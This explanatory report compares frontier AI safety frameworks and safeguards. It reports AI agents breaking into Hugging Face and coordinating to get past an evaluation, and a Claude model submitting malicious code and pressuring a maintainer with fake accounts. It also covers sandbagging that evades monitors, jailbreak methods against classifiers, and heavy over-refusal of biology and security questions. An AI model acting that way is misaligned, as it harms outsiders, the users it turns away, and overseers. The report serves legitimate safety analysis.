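Anthropic ran a human uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute found no comparable trial at the six other companies it examined, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

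The control group scored 25 percent on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for ASL-3, the stricter of its two sets of safeguards at the time, so it released Opus 4 with them.

A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but the groups were tiny. In a group of eight, one person who scores 100 instead of 60 raises the average by five points. The participants also only had to write plans, not grow anything, and a lack of practical laboratory skill may be what stops most amateurs.

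A larger trial tested that skill directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do physical laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses, using either language models or the internet alone. Only 5.2 percent of the model group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best.

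The results of the two trials are compatible, because a model could greatly improve a written plan without doing much to help someone who keeps contaminating their samples.

To test the threat model involving experts, Anthropic needs expert participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the company's November 2026 exercise, which had 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Participants had 16 hours. Thirteen of the 16 in the virus scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they couldn't have finished in that time without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5.

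Those figures suggest that the model saved a lot of time, but they are opinions about what would have happened without it, whereas the 2025 trial had a group that actually worked without it. The quality of the work also limited the danger, since no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility and Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agreed.

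### The three companies' frameworks

The frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ most in what they require after a model crosses a threshold.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
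| Main dangers tested | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves AI | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, harmful action by the model itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Who decides | Company leaders, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, with some powers of review for an outside trust | Internal councils on safety, responsibility and compliance |
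| After a threshold | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | An argument, in a published Risk Report, about the remaining risk and the safeguards | A reviewed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before release |

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its main ones, so staff have time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. For automated AI research, it wants the safety argument before large-scale internal use as well as before release, since a model could do damage inside the company without reaching a customer.

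OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may be less strict in practice than it looks in the table. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, praised the clearer structure but objected that the framework did not specify a level of assurance for safeguards. Without one, two honest reviewers could read the same evidence about a filter and disagree about whether it was good enough.

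The framework may not last much longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" it and said the company needed a broader approach. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newer practices in September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, it described those practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They include a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

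The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to remain in force, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a separate document about legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

Anthropic has already made a large change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the first two versions, a model that reached a capability threshold needed a specified level of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide them. Staff therefore tried to show that each new model was below the next threshold, which was getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out now took more subjective judgment than the company would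 like (Anthropic, 2026).

Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which keeps the thresholds but makes fewer decisions depend on them. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work. Version 3.0 also removed the general promise to pause. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it may still pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it.

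The newer approach makes the uncertainty of the tests clearer and can account for several models at once. But it also leaves outsiders much less able to predict which result would stop a release. Anthropic has partly made up for this by giving more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

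### When a result changed a decision

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic tested under version 3. The company did not offer it to the public in April 2026 because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model.

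The restriction on Mythos Preview was apparently a judgment about this particular model, informed by test results but not required by them. *Section 2*, an online summary of those results, reports that the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, but that Anthropic still considered catastrophic risk low. No biological threshold forced the restriction. Anthropic's system cards also report hacking tests separately from those under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

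In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These results support caution, but they don't show a general leap in hacking ability.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic made a model of this class generally available. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two versions. Fable 5, the version for general use, passes some requests about hacking and other risky subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that some of those requests would be harmless. Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went first to cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2,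 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It then launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 for two reasons that are hard to separate. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during the ExploitGym test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

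Early tests of Astra produced strong results. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. A large training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August.

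On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. Because of the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of development, tightened security and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted this would also delay some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI has attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and Astra's abilities, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the evaluation alone would have caused.

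### What the tests can miss

A model may score low only because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out what it can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and it began tracking such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush, though this gives a model longer to improve between tests.

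Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the breach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, so that monitoring depends less on someone correctly guessing which model is dangerous.

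A high score can also mislead if the task differs too much from a real attack. Astra's browser exploit is strong evidence of skill at attacking browsers, but a criminal trying to shut down a hospital would also have to get into its network, avoid notice and find the right machines. Anthropic had a similar problem when testing for political manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's harmful-manipulation thresholds, but the test used simulated people and was apparently so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive.

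The automated tests for novel biological weapons use harmless substitute tasks, such as designing RNA sequences. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, noted that the newest of these tests seemed to date from May. New tests take time to build, so a company that releases a stronger model every few months can run out of hard ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both reply, in effect, that no single test is decisive, so they also use exercises with people and attacks by specialists.

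Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. For capability tests, the worst case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could do this without being detected by OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said that it had pushed Astra to evade the monitors in the experiments that showed this, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. Anthropic said its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, although the model was unusually good at completing secret side tasks undetected.

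Sandbagging makes a low score less reliable, but it can't produce a working exploit. It is therefore a weaker objection to OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical than to Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The poor judgment that experts saw in Mythos 5.2 could in principle have been deliberate, but there is no sign that it was, and ordinary incompetence is a much simpler explanation. Still, the more a company relies on a model's failures to justify releasing it, the more it needs independent evidence that those failures are genuine.

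AI companies largely evaluate their own models. Anthropic ran most of Mythos 5.1's evaluations in-house, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to find it safe enough. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", without saying what biology score would have crossed the threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold for automated AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

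Companies that grade their own models don't always do so in their own favour. Anthropic accepted stricter safeguards for Opus 4 when it could not rule out danger, and OpenAI gave Astra a rating that delayed the product. Both companies also use outside testers. One of them, METR, had findings on automated research that were consistent with Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1.

In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. Assessors who can question staff and see internal evidence should catch more problems than readers of a system card, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

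## How companies decide which risks belong to which track

Before a company sets a capability threshold for a danger, it has to decide whether the danger belongs in its frontier safety framework. If the company leaves it out, product safety staff keep handling it, and the company usually makes no promise about what it will do when test results are bad.

### OpenAI's entry rules

OpenAI's rules are the easiest to examine because it lists them. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers only severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, that means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work addresses many less severe harms.

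OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The company says Meta's framework influenced these criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Staff can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Fears that come with no account of how the harm would happen |
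| Measurable | Staff can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm | Dangers that nobody can yet test for |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in severe harm | Most fraud, harassment and individual acts of violence |
| Net new | Nobody could do this at the same scale or cost, or with the same skills, using the tools of about 2021 | Harm that people could already do as easily without advanced AI |
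| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once it has begun | Gradual harm that there is still time to correct |

The date in OpenAI's "net new" criterion is before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the company compares its models with a world that had no useful chatbots. If it compared each model with the previous one, its models could go from harmless to catastrophic in small steps, none of which counted as new. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly uses a baseline without generative AI. Both companies may still consider rivals' models later, when they decide how strong their own safeguards need to be.

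The "measurable" criterion can exclude a very large danger. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities, partly because much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so its staff can't fully study the risk. Anyone building one would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons and tests the refusals, as it does for many ordinary product risks.

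OpenAI put nuclear weapons in an intermediate group called Research Categories, for risks where it works on threat models and tests but hasn't set High and Critical thresholds. The other four risks in the group concern what a model might do by itself: act for a long time without human direction, copy itself and resist shutdown, undermine its safeguards, or deliberately do badly on tests.

OpenAI makes these judgments itself, and its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and let outsiders enforce them.

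### Thousands of injuries, one at a time

OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths or injuries to happen in a single event. According to the October 2025 estimate, 560,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 1 percent of them suffered grave injury because of the product, that would be 5,600 people, which is on the scale given in the definition.

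The 1 percent is hypothetical, and nobody has established that ChatGPT causes grave injury at anything like that rate. But the rate wouldn't have to be that high, since 0.36 percent would already mean about 2,000 people.

To find how many injuries the chatbot caused, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who didn't use it. Suppose 4 percent of the users were seriously injured, but 3 percent would have been injured anyway. The chatbot would then have caused 5,600 of the 22,400 injuries. A company that sees only conversations can't make that comparison.

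The hypothetical case meets some of the other criteria fairly well. A chatbot that encourages a delusion could plausibly lead to someone getting badly hurt. Whether the harm is net new is debatable, because people had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, but only chatbots could answer their questions. The risk is harder to measure because dangerous-capability evaluations look for unusual skill, and a model needs very little skill to agree with someone who is losing touch with reality.

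The case most clearly fails the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, which is also the best reason to treat it differently from a biological attack. A company can notice and correct gradual harm. If the 5,600 injuries were spread evenly over a year, there would be about 108 a week, and a company that noticed the problem and fully fixed it after ten weeks would prevent more than four-fifths of them. But changing the model after someone has released a contagious pathogen does nothing for the people the pathogen infects.

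Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about manipulation. It recommends the same level of security against theft for models that cross its manipulation, hacking or weapons thresholds. It cites the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to require costlier protection.

The argument depends on the company looking for harm, and in March 2025 OpenAI's investigators weren't looking for psychological distress. A correction also comes too late for anyone who has already died. The difference in speed is a good reason to test for weapons skills before release and count distressed users afterwards, provided that the company does count them and acts on what it finds.

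Some harms may fall between these extremes, such as a chemical attack that kills dozens of people. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and another for models that might undermine human control, but none for manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

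### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger in its first framework but removed it in the April 2025 version. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as the state laws it supports on showing where AI-generated content comes from.

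OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. The likely candidates are "net new", because propaganda is very old, and "instantaneous or irremediable", because people usually have time to answer a false claim. Elections are a difficult case because, although a campaign may last for months, voters can't easily reverse the result if they learn the next day that someone deceived them.

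Fortune reported that safety and security experts were divided over OpenAI's new framework, with some praising its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had "downgraded and excluded" key areas of risk.

Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably follow. By November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation among the four areas where the company thought severe harm was most likely. The company still calls the threshold exploratory.

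It has also tried to measure the danger. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. King distinguishes manipulation, which exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses to get people to make harmful choices, from persuasion that uses facts and evidence to help them. A model that frightens someone into a bad medical decision, for example, is manipulating them.

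*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an experiment covering public policy, finance and health. The researchers recorded each participant's views on a subject, then randomly assigned participants to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, a model without those instructions, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measured the participants' attitudes again and looked at their choices. According to the paper, the researchers gave some decisions real-world stakes so that they weren't relying only on what people said they believed.

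The models were least effective at manipulating people about health, where the researchers tracked which dietary supplements participants preferred. Success on one topic did not predict success on another. Models used manipulative tactics most often when the researchers told them to.

These studies weaken the argument that nobody can measure manipulation. They don't show that manipulation can cause severe harm, because steering someone towards a different supplement is far less serious than causing thousands of deaths. King also warns that results from a controlled setting may not predict behaviour outside it. Because the results varied by topic, a company can't assume that a test about investments also covers elections.

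The choice of framework may matter less than how a company trains its models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) retested how willing models were to persuade people on harmful subjects. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had become less willing and Google's Gemini more willing, even though Google DeepMind had added manipulation to its framework and OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. The test measured willingness, not skill, so it doesn't show that Gemini was the most dangerous of the three. But a model that readily tries to radicalise people is already a product safety problem, whether or not it is good at it.

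### Emotional reliance and planned violence

A user can become dependent on a chatbot without anyone intending to manipulate them. OpenAI's framework mentions emotional well-being only in the passage on persuasion, as something the company studies outside the framework. In October 2025, when OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

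OpenAI now checks for reliance before launch, as it does for weapons skills, but the October announcement didn't specify a score that would block a model's release.

Testers can check whether a model tells a lonely user that it understands him better than his friends do, but they can't tell whether he will still be talking to it for six hours a day months later.

Violence planned with a chatbot has more in common with the dangers in the framework. Someone who asks for help with a shooting means to kill, and the harm is immediate and permanent. The framework still excludes such violence because a shooting is very unlikely to kill thousands of people, and because attackers didn't need AI to carry one out in 2021. If the same person asked for help making a pathogen, with the same intention, the request would fall under the framework.

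OpenAI treats violence as a matter of community safety. Its *Safety* news page lists a community safety report from 30 October 2026, announced together with new protections for teenagers. The cover image is labelled "An update on violence prevention". This classification is reasonable, but the division is less clear when reading a conversation. A user may write about wanting to kill people long before mentioning how, so staff who look for violence and staff who look for weapons development may need to notice the same messages.

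### When the tests themselves cause harm

Two tests in July 2026 affected outsiders who had never agreed to take part. This made it much harder to argue that product safety work deals with present harm and dangerous-capability evaluation with future harm.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test run by OpenAI. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that OpenAI had been evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought OpenAI had no malicious intent but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

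On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of them, METR, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past the evaluation.

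OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that an internal research model was the main cause. It also calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind that it has found from its models. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

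The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the other test, on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, that no harm resulted. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

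The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said that attacking would be harmful when testers asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real work.

Neither event came close to causing thousands of deaths, so on severity alone both would belong with product safety. But the people affected weren't using the product, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in wasn't a product. A usage policy couldn't have protected Hugging Face, because no customer had broken one. Both events involved abilities that dangerous-capability evaluations are designed to find, and the harm, or the risk of it, arose while testers were looking for them.

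OpenAI had foreseen part of this, warning in its 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. The framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High hacking ability. But a test may not count as a deployment, and the framework still listed acting alone for long periods only as a Research Category. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap. It requires a judgment that the remaining risk of misaligned behaviour is acceptable before release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

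In a July report, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model was widely used inside the company. OpenAI has since moved in that direction. In September, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI is now watching unreleased models for harm as it happens, much as product safety staff watch conversations with customers.

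Even with better monitoring, switching off a model's safeguards and connecting it to the internet makes a test more informative but also makes an accident more dangerous to people outside the test. Tests for future dangers therefore need their own protections for those people.

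## Safeguards that serve both tracks, and where their needs conflict

A suicidal student and someone planning to make nerve gas may use the same chatbot. At Anthropic, the Safeguards organisation deals with both. It includes policy writers, engineers, data scientists, investigators and enforcement staff. Before a release, its staff test for both kinds of harm, and Anthropic brings in governments and other companies for the tests on hacking and weapons.

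A smaller Safeguards Research Team studies how to resist jailbreaks, automate red-teaming and monitor models. When Anthropic announced the team, it wanted the monitoring to cover both misuse by users and misbehaviour by the models. The researchers work closely with the rest of Safeguards, so they can quickly learn whether an idea works in a real product.

### One pipeline with different rules

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for what content to allow and what to block. They use the rules to generate artificial training examples, train a classifier on those examples, and choose how suspicious an exchange has to look before the system stops it.

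Staff can reuse most of this for another danger by changing the rules and the examples. For hacking, they collected forbidden exchanges, altered them to imitate likely jailbreaks and added attacks from automated red-teamers. For self-harm, they could write the rules with clinicians and show a helpline when a conversation is flagged, instead of blocking it. Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each detecting a different harm.

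*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that needs less computing power. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes, screens every exchange. This adds very little computation because the model has already done most of it. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier reads it, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, since it only sends exchanges for a closer look.

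The new design also checks each answer together with the question, as self-harm classifiers need to do too. The previous design checked them separately, and attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden question through computer code or by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against a version that checked the question and answer together. That is about half the rate, although two is too few to be confident about the size of the improvement.

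The classifiers now add far less to the compute needed to run a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first system added 23.7 percent. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their 2026 system uses a fortieth of the compute of their single-stage version, which used about one and a half times as much as the first system. Together these figures suggest that the 2026 system adds around 1 percent. The first system also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The 2026 system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

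In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two jailbreaks that disguised both the question and the answer cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 32 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

Anthropic's newest method, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), uses one check for every kind of harm. After each reply, the system prompts Claude to assess the safety of the conversation by stating whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words.

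At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures exclude any harms that both classifiers missed. A user who has tricked Claude into answering may also have tricked it into thinking the conversation is safe. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

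### Investigations and red-teaming

In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations. By September 2026 it was reporting similar campaigns by criminals and hacktivists. The methods its investigators use to link accounts also work against spammers and fraudsters. By January 2027 Anthropic wants to have a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human help, starting with hacking on some of its products.

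A test for misuse can lead to an ordinary product fix. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, staff found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. They built new detection methods and a way to switch it off for suspicious accounts.

Automated red-teaming is also useful on both tracks. In October 2026 Anthropic compared its automated system with outsiders who had tried to break its biological weapons classifiers for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, whereas the human contests had taken weeks or months. To test conversations about suicide, Anthropic has a Claude model play a user whose character and tactics its policy experts have specified. Unlike the attacker in the weapons test, which can try anything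 that might get past the classifier, this simulated user has to be believable as someone in distress.

### What a mistake costs

If a self-harm classifier misses a message, one person may not see a helpline when they need it and could die, whereas thousands could die if a weapons classifier misses the exchange that completes a plot. OpenAI's 2025 estimates imply that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, presumably mostly in everyday language. Requests for advanced help with a pathogen are far rarer, and it may take a specialist to tell a vaccine project from a weapon.

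Repeated messages make it easier to notice a distressed person but harder to stop an attacker. Suppose each classifier catches 90 percent of the messages it should and, unlike in practice, its mistakes are independent. If a distressed person sent three messages that should be flagged, the chance of catching at least one would be 99.9 percent. But an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one request through. Banning accounts at the first flag would cut the attacker's chance to 10 percent, but it would also ban many virologists whose legitimate questions were flagged by mistake. A banned attacker can also try to open another account, so Safeguards works to block fraudulent sign-ups.

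Blocking is usually a poor response to distress. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would discuss self-harm carefully instead of refusing to talk about it. On Claude.ai, the system prompt adds further safety instructions. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with and without that prompt:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without the system prompt | On Claude.ai, with it |
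|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful single requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Longer self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Harmless self-harm questions refused | 0% | 0.45% |

The prompt made the model much safer in long conversations about self-harm, even with a 14-point margin of error on the 60 percent figure, and it caused very few extra refusals. That trade-off seems worthwhile. But Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that block hacking and biology requests in the finished product, so the near-zero refusal rates don't measure how often the product turned away biologists with legitimate questions.

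### Claude Fable 5 and the people it turned away

At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 passed risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Its classifiers covered hacking, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic told users whenever Opus took over and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" a day after the launch triggered the switch.

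Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5 percent of sessions is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or exploits. Outside testers found that the effect was highly concentrated in certain subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus on about 8 percent of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

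Anthropic chose a very broad biology classifier because developing a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over the summer, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In August, Anthropic said the new version had reduced biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable, by about 85 percent in its tests. People could now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. But requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained least.

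In cybersecurity, Anthropic tried to find tasks that help defenders more than attackers. Fable 5.1, released in September, can look for flaws in source code, which a program's owner normally has, but it blocks the same search in compiled programs, the finished form that an attacker is more likely to have. Some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer interruptions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5. On hacking tests, its classifiers triggered so consistently that Anthropic considered its performance nearly identical to that of the older Opus 4.8.

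Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company charges customers for requests blocked by the biology classifier, even if Fable has written nothing, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The classifiers also check files and search results that Claude reads, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious.

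Verification programmes give some specialists access to a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic checks who they are and what they do before granting access. This should work well for a large laboratory, but a student or an independent security researcher may have more trouble proving they are legitimate.

A company also has a strong reason to tolerate false alarms, since one successful jailbreak can leave every customer without the model for a while. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a jailbreak prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. When Fable returned, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

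### Thirty days of customer data

Many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic deleted their conversations immediately. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that conversations be stored for 30 days, even for these customers. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Nothing changed for people with personal accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

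Companies have a reason to store conversations because a skilled attacker can divide a job among many sessions and accounts, each of which looks harmless. If the company deletes each conversation as soon as a classifier has checked it, investigators have little evidence to link them. They may still have a list of past flags, since Anthropic keeps classifier results even under its zero-retention agreements, but a flag is much less informative without the conversation. Stored conversations also help staff find false positives, so giving up some privacy could eventually reduce the number of scientists who are wrongly blocked.

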